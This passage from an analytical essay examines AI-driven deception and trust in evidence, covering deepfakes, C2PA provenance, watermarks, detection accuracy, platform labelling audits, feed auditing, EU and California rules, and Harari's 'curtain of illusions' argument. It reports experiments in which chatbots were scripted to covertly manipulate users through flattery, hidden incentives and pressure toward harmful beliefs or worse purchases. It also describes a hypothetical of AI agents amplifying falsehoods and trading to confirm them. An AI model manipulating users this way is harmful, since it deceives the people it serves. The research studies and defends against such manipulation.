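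Rini thinks recordings do even more good by discouraging people from lying. Anyone who describes a public event knows that someone may have recorded it, which gives even dishonest people a reason to be accurate. After Donald Trump fired the FBI director James Comey in 2017, he hinted that he might have tapes of their conversations. No tapes emerged, but Rini points out that the possibility of tapes gave Comey a strong reason to tell the truth.

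This protection could weaken if people start to doubt real recordings. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 30% chance that someone recorded a private meeting. If the public would believe any recording, lying about the meeting carries a 30% risk of exposure. If calling the recording a deepfake would convince the public half the time, the risk falls to 15%. That makes him more likely to lie, even if nobody has made a deepfake or recorded the meeting.

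Rini expects the change to begin with what she calls backstop crises, public disputes that a recording should settle, except that people can plausibly call it fake. She imagines experts arguing over a politician's lip movements for weeks while the public splits along party lines. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes, this election year* reports that experts have already failed to settle some disputes over whether recordings were genuine. After enough of these crises, Rini fears, people will treat a recording like a painting, which is only as reliable as the person who made it.

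The evidence for this is limited. Rini suspects that people give less false testimony now that recording is widespread, but she offers cases rather than measurements. Schiff and colleagues' results on video suggest that the backstop mostly still worked in 2021 and 2022, while Grohmann and colleagues' results suggest that it may be weakening. All these experiments measure how audiences react to a lie. To test Rini's main fear, researchers would need to measure whether people lie more when they expect others to doubt recordings.

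### Trust before deepfakes

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, thinks such predictions are wrong about where the problem lies. He argues that trust in recordings has always depended on social norms about how people film, edit, caption and share footage, as well as on how cameras work. A newspaper photograph is good evidence partly because a photographer who fakes one can expect to lose her job.

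Habgood-Coote also points to the long history of faked photographs. Rini herself describes a Soviet photograph that censors kept altering until only Stalin remained. People kept using photographs as evidence despite such fakes. If social practices made that possible, better detection software is only part of the answer to deepfakes. It also matters whether institutions punish people who fabricate evidence and whether the public has good reason to trust those institutions.

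Rini anticipates the comparison with photographs and gives several reasons why deepfakes could be worse. People find moving, speaking images more gripping than still ones. A second recording also used to be strong support for a suspicious one, but software that can fake one video of a meeting can fake another. This is a real difference, although a second recording from someone unconnected to the first would still be a good check.

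The Sudanese case supports Habgood-Coote's account. Rumours of a twin can spread without AI, and people who disliked Hmedti had reasons other than technical quality to doubt footage of him. That account is less reassuring about social media feeds, where many videos come from strangers who have no job or reputation to lose.

Fallis's argument is compatible with this point, because some sources are more likely than others to carry fakes. A viewer might reasonably use the first row of the table for a newspaper that sacks staff for fabrication and the third row for an anonymous account. The social practices that Habgood-Coote describes therefore help determine how much information a video carries.

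### The cost of constant doubt

People who can't tell which sources deserve trust may decide to doubt everything. Cuihua Shen, a professor of communication at the University of California, Davis, argues in the university's *How to spot AI-generated images* that scepticism by default is inefficient. People used to save effort by believing what they saw. Now each person would have to keep checking pictures one by one, although the cause lies in the system that spreads them.

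Shen compares misinformation to pollution. A few people can contaminate a shared supply of information, just as a few can contaminate a reservoir that everyone uses. Platforms could reduce the spread of bad content, but they may profit from the attention it attracts, while their users spend time and effort dealing with it. Shen teaches media literacy herself but doesn't think it is enough, and she points out that blaming a scam victim's lack of training can draw attention away from the wider causes.

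Her argument is about who should bear the burden, so it doesn't help people decide what to believe in the meantime. Public remedies also carry risks. Singapore passed a law in 2019 that penalises people and platforms for sharing false or misleading content, and critics say ministers can use it to silence or punish opponents. A minister who can officially declare a true report false gains more from the liar's dividend than someone who can only deny it.

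General doubt about footage also harms some people more than others. A broadcaster can answer doubts by releasing the original files or naming the reporter who was there. A teenager who filmed a beating on her phone may have nothing but the clip. If viewers become equally suspicious of all footage, she will have a harder time than the broadcaster convincing them, which helps the attackers.

People therefore need to match their trust to the reliability of each source more than they need to trust less overall. Suppose a reader sees 1,000 reports, half from a source that is right 95% of the time and half from one that is right 45% of the time. If she is equally sceptical of both and believes a random 70% of the reports, she accepts about 490 true ones and 210 false ones. If she believes everything from the better source and nothing from the other, she accepts 475 true reports and 25 false ones.

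She can do this without judging any report by its appearance, but she has to know how reliable each source is and that each report really came from the source it names. Signed records of origin could help confirm where a report came from.

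## Checks that do not depend on a person's eye

A reader who trusts a newspaper still has to know whether a photograph carrying its name really came from it. A signed record attached to the file might show this, but looking harder at the picture won't. Other checks search the file for a hidden mark, run it through a detection program or compare it with other sources. For feeds and chatbots, where there may be no fake item to find, someone has to examine the system that chose the posts or wrote the replies.

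### Signed records of origin

The best-known system for recording provenance, meaning where a file came from and how it was changed, is C2PA. It takes its name from the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. According to Agenda Digitale's *L'AI ha rotto la realtà*, more than 500 companies are involved in the project, including Adobe, Microsoft, Google, Sony and the BBC. Suppose a photographer with a compatible camera takes a picture at a council meeting:

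1. **Capture.** The camera creates a manifest, a block of data that can include the device and the time. It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture.
2. **Signature.** The camera signs the manifest and the hash with a secret key. A certificate links that key to whoever is responsible for it, such as the camera's manufacturer.
3. **Edits.** When the photographer crops the picture in compatible software, the program adds the crop to the record, calculates a new hash and signs again.
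4. **Publication.** A platform that supports the system reads the manifest and shows viewers where the picture came from, which programs changed it and whether they used AI.
5. **Verification.** A checking program recalculates the hash and compares it with the signed one. It then confirms that the signature is valid and that it trusts the organisation that issued the certificate.

If someone swaps a councillor's face in a picture but leaves the manifest in place, the hashes no longer match and the check fails. But a screenshot of the altered picture is a new file with no manifest, so the checking program can't distinguish it from the many ordinary pictures that never had one.

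Removing the record takes no skill, and people often do it by accident. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, found in October 2025 that just saving an AI-generated video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere removed the data that many platforms use to label AI content.

A valid provenance record doesn't prove that a picture is truthful. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes a file's history from its authenticity, which includes whether it truthfully represents real events. A camera can correctly sign a photograph of a screen showing a deepfake. A genuine, signed photograph of a riot can also appear under a caption that names the wrong city.

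Signed records therefore help honest people prove that their footage is genuine more than they help viewers catch forgers. The teenager who filmed a beating could use one to show that nobody had altered her clip since her phone signed it. But she would need a phone that signs its recordings and would have to keep the original file, because the copy she posts may lose its record.

### Hidden watermarks

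A watermark puts the signal in the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot or an upload that removes the manifest. Google's SynthID is a well-known example. In a picture, a watermark is a pattern of tiny pixel changes that a detector can recognise but people can't see. In text, it can be a slight preference for some words over others.

In a simplified version of a text watermark, a secret key divides the possible words into two halves each time the model chooses a word, and the model slightly favours one half. About 50% of the words in ordinary text would come from the favoured half, compared with perhaps 60% in the model's text. A detector with the key can find this difference by counting the favoured words, though no reader would notice it.

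| Text | Favoured words expected | Chance that unmarked text has at least as many |
|---|---|---|
| 200 word choices, unedited | 120 | About 0.3% |
| 200 word choices, half of them replaced | 110 | About 9% |
| 20 word choices, unedited | 12 | About 25% |

A detector can identify a watermark in a long text fairly reliably, but editing weakens the signal and a short message contains too little of it. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more watermarked texts. Picture watermarks involve the same trade-off, although a picture has far more room for a signal than a short message.

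A missing watermark doesn't show that a picture is genuine. The picture may come from a generator that never adds that watermark, or someone may have damaged the mark. TikTok's detection tool looks for both watermarks and C2PA data. According to EBU Spotlight, the company warns that these signals may be weak if someone has removed the metadata, if the watermark has degraded, or if the content is older than the marking system.

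A watermark can also help recover a lost manifest by pointing to a copy stored elsewhere. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* describes a Microsoft report that modelled 60 combinations of manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. A fingerprint is a code calculated from the content, which a checker can look up in a database of known files. Only 20 of the combinations gave high confidence, and all 20 involved either a valid manifest or a watermark that led to one.

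The researchers counted possible combinations, not how often each occurs, so their result does not mean the system works for a third of the pictures people see. If most files in a feed have neither a manifest nor a watermark, the system will be inconclusive for most of them.

### What platforms show their users

Few people will check a file's manifest themselves, so these systems depend on platforms to read the marks and display a label. In March 2026, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reported a test with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105.

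Some failures had causes other than the platforms. Meta, which sits on C2PA's steering committee, did not appear to be adding C2PA data to files made on its meta.ai site. Whether a file got a label also depended on the device used to upload it.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) is a broader audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The researchers uploaded content from ten popular AI tools and found that the platforms labelled 61% of the files that carried standard AI signals. The platforms also often removed those signals, so a file downloaded from one of them and posted elsewhere would often no longer carry them. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

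The 61% does not show that labelling has improved since March. Rijsbosch and colleagues counted only files that carried signals a platform could read, while Indicator's test included files from Meta that lacked C2PA data. The two audits also covered different platforms and tools. A comparison with a similar test Indicator ran in October 2025 is better evidence of progress. Every platform except Instagram had since increased the share it labelled correctly.

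Labels were less common on posts about important public issues. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts on topics such as elections and public health, and experts examined 500 of them for deepfakes. The platform had labeled only 33% of the deepfakes they identified, although these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

The experts identified deepfakes by eye, so this figure leaves out any that fooled them. The researchers also counted convincing fakes made without AI, such as game footage that passes for a real event, and these would carry no AI signal. The true labelling rate for AI deepfakes could therefore be higher or lower than 33%.

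An unlabelled video is only slightly more likely to be genuine than the average video. Suppose 100 of 1,000 videos are deepfakes, and a platform labels 33 of those and none of the genuine ones. The remaining 967 videos include 67 deepfakes, so an unlabelled video still has about a 7% chance of being a deepfake, compared with 10% across all 1,000 videos.

Platforms also mislabel human work. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found nine platforms that said they looked for signals added when AI content is made. Pinterest also uses programs that judge the picture itself, and these can mistake a photographer's picture for an AI-generated one. Only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal an AI label on their own work.

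### Detection programs

A detection program can check a file that has no manifest or watermark, because it looks for traces that generation or editing leaves. Developers train these programs on known fakes, and the programs often do worse on footage that differs from their training material.

In early 2025, a US judge sent researchers at Northwestern University a real video of himself chopping wood and asked them to turn it into a deepfake. They replaced his face with other people's, and the detection programs failed to identify the results as fake. The camera moved and zoomed, and his face was often small and sometimes partly out of view. These conditions are normal in home videos but rare in the collections that researchers use for testing.

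In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) compared 95 deepfake detectors with 200 people. Half the people judged clips from DF40, a standard collection in which faces are mostly visible and point towards the camera. The other half judged videos that volunteers had recorded at home, and face-swapped versions of them. Each person saw 60 videos from a set of 1,000, half of them fake.

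| Who judged the video | Accuracy on DF40 | Accuracy on home videos |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| One detector | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| Several people combined | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| The detectors combined | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

On home videos, the average detector did barely better than chance, while the average person did much better than the 57% in earlier video experiments. People may have done well partly because of how the fakes were made. The researchers used public face-swapping tools to imitate what a non-expert might produce, so the result may not apply to videos generated entirely from a prompt.

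The comparison is also between averages, and the 95 programs included both weak and strong ones. The researchers trained 32 designs on three older or standard collections, whereas a court or newsroom would choose the best detector it could find and might train it on home videos. But the scores on home videos clustered so tightly around 54% that none of these detectors is likely to have been much use on them.

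When 100 people each judged 60 of 1,000 videos, each video received about six judgments on average. Combining these judgments raised accuracy by more than 14 percentage points. Six people who judge a clip independently may therefore be a better check than a program.

Postiglione and colleagues also looked at serious errors, in which a combined judgment was both confident and wrong. People made these errors mostly by taking deepfakes for real, while the detectors made them only by classifying real videos as fake. No video led both groups to make a serious error, and combining people's judgments with the detectors' eliminated these errors.

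The evidence for this pattern is thin, because the combined detectors made only eight confident errors across both sets. The combined groups made so few such errors that they would probably have shared none by chance alone. Adding detectors improved accuracy on DF40, but on home videos people did just as well without them. The finding still suggests that a detector's alarm should prompt people to take a second look but not settle the matter.

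A detector's confidence score may not help people decide when to trust the detector. On home videos, the detectors were almost as confident when they were wrong (80%) as when they were right (82%). People's confidence was more informative, at 77% when they were wrong and 90% when they were right.

Text detectors also have weaknesses. Pangram did very well on essays and articles in the studies described earlier, but Indicator reported in June 2026 that Pangram often misclassifies chatbot text written in rhyme. Although few people need to check poems, the result shows that a detector can perform worse on unfamiliar material.

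### Leaving the page

Lateral reading means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it, instead of looking for clues on the page itself. A reader who finds a dramatic claim about a vaccine on an unfamiliar institute's site could open a new tab and search for the institute's name. She might find that a company selling a rival treatment funds the institute, which she could not have learned from the site's professional design or confident writing.

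Looking for other reports of an event works even on perfect fakes, because it doesn't depend on finding an error in them. If a video shows a bridge collapsing in a large city, local newspapers and the emergency services should have reported it. If they haven't, that is evidence against the video, however convincing it looks. The method is weaker for events that few people would have witnessed, such as a private conversation, and in the first minutes after an event, when nobody else has reported it yet.

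People often don't use a second source even when it is one click away. In an experiment in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot travel assistant warmly recommended one Paris hotel over another that was cheaper and had better Google ratings. Both hotels were real, and the researchers linked to their Google listings. Among participants who received no warning, half chose the recommended hotel.

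Checking a claim against other sources helps only if those sources are independent of each other. Ten websites that copied the same press release count as one piece of evidence, as do ten accounts run by a single operator. A reader can sometimes find the common origin by following links back to the earliest report or by noticing the same unusual phrase in every version.

An AI summary makes that harder. Suppose the reader asks a chatbot whether the vaccine claim is true, and it finds and summarises the institute's page and two sites that copied it. The summary uses new wording and may sound neutral, so it looks like a fourth source although it adds no evidence. She can reduce this risk by opening the pages the chatbot cites, but if it cites none, she can't tell what the answer is based on.

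Chatbots are also poor at checking videos directly. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports a test by NewsGuard, a company that analyses media. NewsGuard made 20 videos of false claims with OpenAI's Sora, removed the visible watermark, and asked three chatbots whether the videos were real or AI-generated. Grok failed to identify them as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. The test included no genuine videos, so it doesn't show how often the chatbots would mistake real videos for AI-generated ones.

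Grok also failed in 30% of cases when the moving "Sora" logo was still visible. Asked about one video of supposed fighter jet deliveries, it took the logo as a sign that the footage came from "Sora News", a news organisation that does not exist. In another check, The Decoder's writer gave ChatGPT a Sora video with its C2PA data intact, and ChatGPT confidently replied that it could find none. A program built to read C2PA data is better suited to inspecting it.

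### Warnings during a conversation

A signature or watermark can show that a machine wrote a reply, which everyone may already know, but it cannot reveal a chatbot's hidden goal. A second program could monitor the conversation and warn the user, if it can detect what the chatbot is doing.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings with 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot secretly tried to move each person towards a harmful belief about the topic they had chosen. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half used an ordinary chat window, and the rest used an interface called DISARM.

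After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM warned users that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply showed whether it used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users who clicked on a reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation.

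Before and after the chat, participants rated how true the belief was from 0 to 100. Their ratings rose by an average of 15.3 points in the ordinary chat and 3.3 points with DISARM, the 78% reduction the researchers report. The 12-point difference is more dependable than the percentage, because some of the increase in both groups may have had nothing to do with the chatbot. The software offered people topics on which their first ratings were low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again.

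DISARM took its warnings from a plan that the chatbot wrote before each reply. The plan named the tactic and incentive the chatbot was about to use, so DISARM did not have to infer them. Smith and colleagues call this oracle access. They chose it to test the effect of accurate warnings separately from the difficulty of producing them. A user of a commercial chatbot would not have such a plan.

The researchers had tried to produce the warnings from the text of the conversation alone. Two of them, who knew the list of tactics, labelled the tactics in 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.35 to 0.49, so a program has no clear standard to learn from. A language model's labels hardly matched theirs, with a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11.

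The chatbot's instructions may also have made the warnings look more effective. It was instructed to back off when a user resisted, so a warning that led someone to object could also have led the chatbot to push less. A chatbot designed to sell persistently might change tactics instead. The experiment also had no honest chatbot, so it does not show whether false warnings would make people reject good advice.

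Even with accurate warnings, people seldom challenged the chatbot's motives (4.6% of their messages) or asked for sources or proof (1.1%). More often they carried on with the conversation (40.5%) or argued with what it had said (28.4%). The warnings may have worked mostly by changing how people read the advice, since people also rated the chatbot's intentions much lower.

AI Watchdog, the system in the experiment with the Paris hotels, did have to detect manipulation from the conversation. An animated dog sat beside the chat and barked when a separate program detected one of five patterns: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in unrequested topics, or encouraging something harmful. The program had no information about which replies the researchers had scripted to be manipulative. But its definitions of the patterns closely matched the instructions for writing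 those replies, which made detection easier than it would be with an unknown chatbot.

The researchers divided 150 participants into five groups of 30. Each participant planned a trip and researched a presentation with an assistant whose 28 replies included ten scripted manipulations.

| Group | Followed the manipulative recommendation |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Briefing before the chat | 60.0% |
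| Briefing plus a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warnings during the chat that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings during the chat that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Of the people who received dismissable warnings, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of those who received no warning. No other group differed significantly from the group that received no warning. But the groups were small, and the differences between the four kinds of help could be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that a dismissable warning is better than a briefing.

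The warnings did not lead people to identify more manipulation themselves. Participants could flag any suspicious message, and 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Flagging was the main outcome the researchers had planned to test, so the system failed on that measure. But participants in the groups with live warnings may have seen little point in flagging a message the system had already warned them about.

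In the two groups that saw live warnings, the program caught nearly nine of the ten scripted manipulations, but it also raised about four alarms per person on the other 18 replies. Human coders found manipulation in only 2% of the replies meant to be neutral, so most of those alarms were false. If the script is treated as correct, the program's hit rate was about 88% and its false alarm rate was about 22%.

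At those rates, about 69% of the alarms in the experiment were right, because more than a third of the replies were manipulative. If only one reply in twenty were manipulative, about one alarm in six would be right. Users might then learn to ignore the alarms or, worse, distrust an honest assistant.

AI Watchdog's detector probably did so much better than the one Smith and colleagues tried because its targets were easier. A chatbot's claim to remember the smell of fresh bread is plainly false, and human coders agreed well on such cases. Smith and colleagues covered 17 tactics and made their chatbot subtle after people in early interviews noticed its manipulation without help. Neither kind of detector could catch an accurate summary that leaves out who paid for a drug trial, because that fact isn't in the conversation.

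### Auditing a feed

To learn how a feed selects posts, someone has to compare the posts it shows with all those it could have shown. In the earlier hospital example, an auditor with access to all 100 reports could work out how strongly the feed favoured good news.

Researchers without access to a platform's data can create test accounts or ask volunteers to share what they see. If one account receives four favourable reports for every unfavourable one and another receives equal numbers, the feed treats the accounts differently. To judge which account, if either, received a fair selection, researchers also need a sample of the reports that neither account received.

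The EU's Digital Services Act provides some of this access. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for yearly independent audits and to give approved researchers data for studying risks to society. The audits check whether a platform complies with the law, so a good result does not mean its feed gives a balanced view of the news. An audit can also become outdated as soon as the platform changes its ranking.

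The same law requires these platforms to offer at least one way of ranking content that does not rely on profiling the user. Someone who switches between the two versions can see roughly what the personalised ranking promotes. If half the posts about the hospital are favourable in one version and 80% in the other, she can see the ranking's effect on the accounts and topics that both versions cover, but not what those accounts left out.

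Choosing their own ranking gives people more control, but it isn't an independent check. The experiment on X found that past ranking can affect even a chronological feed. A user who designs her own filter may also block the posts that would correct her mistakes, so she needs a source outside the feed to correct them.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets two main duties for AI-generated media. Companies that provide generators must put machine-readable marks in everything the generators produce. People and organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must visibly disclose that it is artificial. Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but the changes known as the Omnibus give systems already on the market until early December to comply.

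Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that the Act's disclosure duty exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, which could cover many of the people who post deepfakes on social media. A forger who ignores the law can also remove the marks before posting.

Article 50 applies to those who make AI content, while the Digital Services Act covers the platforms that spread it. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, public health and other public interests. It lists prominent deepfake labels as one possible measure but doesn't strictly require them, so a platform could miss many deepfakes without automatically breaking the law. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) describes official guidance recommending clear labels that stay attached when people share a post on the same platform.

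California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, has applied since 2 August 2026 to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. These companies must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems generate, give users the option of a visible one, and offer a free tool for detecting their own content. In a test published on 12 August 2026, Indicator found detectors from only six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of them.

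At the end of 2026, California requires generators to add marks but does not yet require platforms to keep them. From January 2027, large platforms must tell users when a file contains provenance data and must not knowingly remove that data.

These rules do much less about steering. Article 50 also requires chatbots to tell people they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious, but it does not require an operator to reveal what it has told the chatbot to achieve. Disclosing that goal is what weakened persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

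## The argument that AI could create an illusion nobody can detect

Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) warned in a March *New York Times* article, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, that "a curtain of illusions could descend over the whole of humanity". People might never be able to tear it away, they wrote, or even realise it was there. Yuval Noah Harari is a historian, and Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology. They reason that people build laws, money, religions and friendships out of language, so a machine that masters language could influence all of these without brain implants like those in the film *The Matrix*.

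A month later Harari published his own version, *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, in *The Economist*. He is slightly more cautious there, writing that people might end up behind the curtain "if we are not careful". He adds that this could happen if chatbots formed close relationships with people and used those relationships to change their opinions, or if people came to rely on a single AI adviser instead of search engines and newspapers.

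In the joint essay, Harari and colleagues give one example of an existing curtain of illusions, social media, but they also write that everyone is now aware of its downside. That makes it a poor example of an illusion that nobody can detect. They may mean that people know their feeds distort things in general but can't tell which of their own beliefs are wrong. The experiments on reordered feeds are consistent with that claim, but it is much weaker than the claim about the whole of humanity.

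### The cave, the demon and Maya

Both essays compare AI to three older ideas. Plato imagined prisoners who spend their whole lives chained in a cave, facing a wall, and take the shadows on it for reality. They have never seen anything else, so they have nothing to compare the shadows with. René Descartes imagined a malicious demon that produces everything he sees and hears, so all his evidence comes from the demon. In Buddhist and Hindu thought, maya is the world of illusions in which all people live. Harari's account of maya involves no deceiver, because the fictions are in people's own minds.

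The comparison with Descartes' demon fails because a feed controls only part of what a person experiences. A woman who reads on her phone that the bridge in her town has collapsed can go and look at it, whereas the demon would also fake her walk there and her view of the bridge.

The comparison to maya, or illusion, has a different problem. Harari says that people created money and human rights by telling stories, and that they have always lived inside the dreams of other humans. But someone who believes that a banknote will buy bread is right. Culture shapes most of what people believe, so even if AI comes to shape culture, it doesn't follow that people will be deceived. To be deceived, they must believe something false, and for the illusion to be undetectable, they must also have no available way to find out.

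### The argument as five premises

Neither essay sets out its reasoning step by step. A version that evidence could test would run like this:

1. People don't notice individual fabrications.
2. People don't notice curation and steering.
3. Influences that people don't notice change what they believe.
4. The same influence reaches nearly all of a person's sources.
5. The person has no independent check left, or doesn't use the one she has.

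The conclusion is that she holds a false picture of the world and can't recognise it as false. The "or" in the fifth premise covers two very different cases. If she has no check left, the illusion is undetectable, but if she could phone a cousin who lives in the city she is reading about and never does, it is only undetected. The conclusion as Harari and colleagues word it requires that she have no check left.

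The first premise holds for most people looking at a single item. Participants in deepfake experiments averaged 55.5% accuracy, and a deepfake raised no extra suspicion among unwarned viewers in the study by Lewis and colleagues. But a false picture of the world needs many supporting details. Suppose each fake has a 5% chance of making a reader suspicious, independently of the others. After 100 fakes, there is a 99% chance that at least one has made her suspicious. She may reject that fake and still believe the others, but she now has a reason to start checking.

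Curation and steering avoid this problem, since every item may be genuine. When Piccardi and colleagues reordered people's feeds on X, the treated users were almost as likely as the controls to say they had noticed nothing. Only 22% of people reported bias in a chatbot that openly pushed sponsored books. Even if most people now know that feeds are selective, that knowledge alone doesn't tell them how to correct for it, as with the hospital reports. Harari's first proposal, a law requiring AI to disclose that it is AI, wouldn't help much here, since such a label left the chatbot as persuasive as before in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

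The third premise is true of particular beliefs. Chatbots moved political opinions by 9.4 points out of 100 in the largest set of experiments, and seven weeks of X's ranked feed shifted some opinions by about five percentage points. These changes are modest, and the chatbots' effects mostly faded within months. But if the influence continued every day, its effects wouldn't have to last. It also wouldn't always have to overcome an existing opinion. Someone who has never heard of a town may believe the first report she reads of a flood there. Still, the third premise requires such changes to add up to a comprehensive false picture, and nobody has shown that they do.

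### Whether one influence could reach every source

A source is "captured" if it carries the false picture. Suppose a woman has five sources (a newspaper, a feed, a search engine, a chatbot and a well-read friend), and each has a 50% chance of being captured, independently of the others. The chance that all five are captured is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

Now add a 20% chance of one common cause that captures all five together, such as an AI model on which they all rely. In the other 80% of cases the sources are independent, as before:

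chance that all five are captured = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 22.5%

| Number of sources | All captured, no common cause | All captured, with a 20% chance of a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 40% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20.1% |

If the sources are independent, going from five to ten makes it 32 times less likely that all of them are captured. With the common cause, the extra five hardly help, and no number of extra sources of the same kind will bring the chance below 20%. Part of the increase from 3% to 22.5% occurs because the common cause also raises each source's total risk from 50% to 60%. But even with each source's total risk held at 50%, the common cause leaves about a 21% chance that all five are captured.

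She may be misled even if some of her sources are sound. With five independent sources, there is a 50% chance that at least three are captured. If the captured sources all carry the same false story and she believes the majority, she will be wrong half the time. Her sources would disagree about 94% of the time, though, which would warn her. If a common cause captured all of them, they would agree and she would get no warning.

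The fourth premise therefore depends mainly on how likely a common cause is, and competition between AI companies seems to make one unlikely. Google would gain from showing that OpenAI's assistant misleads its users, and vice versa. Pierre Lemieux, replying to Harari on Econlib, argues that the risk is much lower if individuals, companies and decentralised governments share AI freely. He sees more danger in Harari's call for regulation, because a state that controls AI could use it against people who disobey. His argument is a strong reply to the worry about deliberate deception. A government that controlled every assistant in a country would itself be a common cause.

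Models from rival companies can also make the same mistakes by accident. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, matched on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

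A user who asks several chatbots the same question may therefore gain little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so a user who consulted all of them would nearly always have seen the correct answer, but would not have known which model to believe.

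These figures should be discounted somewhat. Good exam questions include a tempting wrong answer that many human candidates also choose, so random choice is too low a baseline. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that accounts for how often each model picks each option. On 46 hard science questions, GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got the same six wrong, and the wrong answers that GPT-4.1 shared with a Claude model tended to be confident. The sample is too small to establish much, and the paper acknowledges that faulty questions may be part of the explanation.

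Shared mistakes on unrelated exam questions also don't add up to a coherent false story. If two models give the same answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, they give different answers in the other 40%, which would alert a user who had asked both. A second chatbot is therefore a weaker check than it seems, but these results don't suggest that all chatbots would give the same false account of an election.

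Rival AI systems could repeat the same falsehood because they read the same material. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, describes a scenario in which an AI agent assigned to report on the mood of the market picks up a fictional social media story about a company's coming collapse. The agent reports it as news, which other AI systems then read and repeat. Agents could also write material that seems to come from several independent sources. Three rival assistants might then confirm the same falsehood and cite different pages for it. The scenario is hypothetical, but it doesn't require the companies behind the assistants to cooperate or even to know it is happening.

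Deceivers can also get in each other's way. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a review of his later book, reports that he also fears "digital anarchy", in which people deliberately spread chaos in public debate. That is close to the opposite of an illusion nobody can detect. If ten campaigns push incompatible stories, readers will see the conflict and may end up believing nothing.

A reader who commented on Lemieux's article raised another objection, that attention is scarcer than text. A hundred million bots would still need to post somewhere people read. This counts against the idea that volume alone could create an illusion, but it applies less to a feed or an assistant that people already open every day.

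### Checks outside the screen

Physical consequences are the strongest check on false beliefs, because nobody can change them by editing what appears on a screen. Someone who reads a false report that the local hospital has closed will learn the truth on going there for treatment, and someone misled about the price of milk will find out when they next buy some. This check works for nearby, practical matters, but it does very little for beliefs about a foreign war, a minister's private conduct or the average price of milk across the country. Many political opinions rest on facts of that kind.

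AI agents might also alter the consequences. Marchal and colleagues suggest that agents with access to markets could make trades that seem to confirm a false prediction. The same thing can happen without AI. A false rumour that a bank is failing can lead its customers to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. After that, people who believe the rumour are no longer under an illusion, even though the rumour caused the failure.

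Friends and neighbours extend what one person can see if they learned what they know in some other way. A neighbour who read the same story in the same feed adds no more than a second copy of the same newspaper would. Nguyen (2018) borrows the newspaper example from Wittgenstein in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*. A neighbour who works as a nurse at the hospital can add something new. On an ordinary street, some people see the inside of schools, courts, warehouses and building sites every day, and anyone who wanted to deceive the whole street about those places would have to deal with what these people see for themselves.

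Professional reporters do the same for distant events, since they can go to a collapsed bridge and see it without needing a model to describe it. But newsrooms also use AI. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of American news articles. Those articles can still be accurate, but a newsroom that does its research with the same chatbot as its readers gives them less of a second opinion. A ranked feed can also leave out a reporter's story, so people who find their news only through the feed may not see it. Readers who subscribe to the paper or type in its address avoid that problem.

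Most people today have independent ways to check most subjects, so for them the first half of the fifth premise is false on those subjects. The second half has much better support, since half of the unwarned participants in the Paris hotel experiment chose the worse hotel. People mostly check things when they are suspicious, and the first two premises give reasons to think they often won't be. The experiments therefore support the claim that an illusion could go undetected far better than the claim that nobody could detect it.

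### One assistant that reads everything

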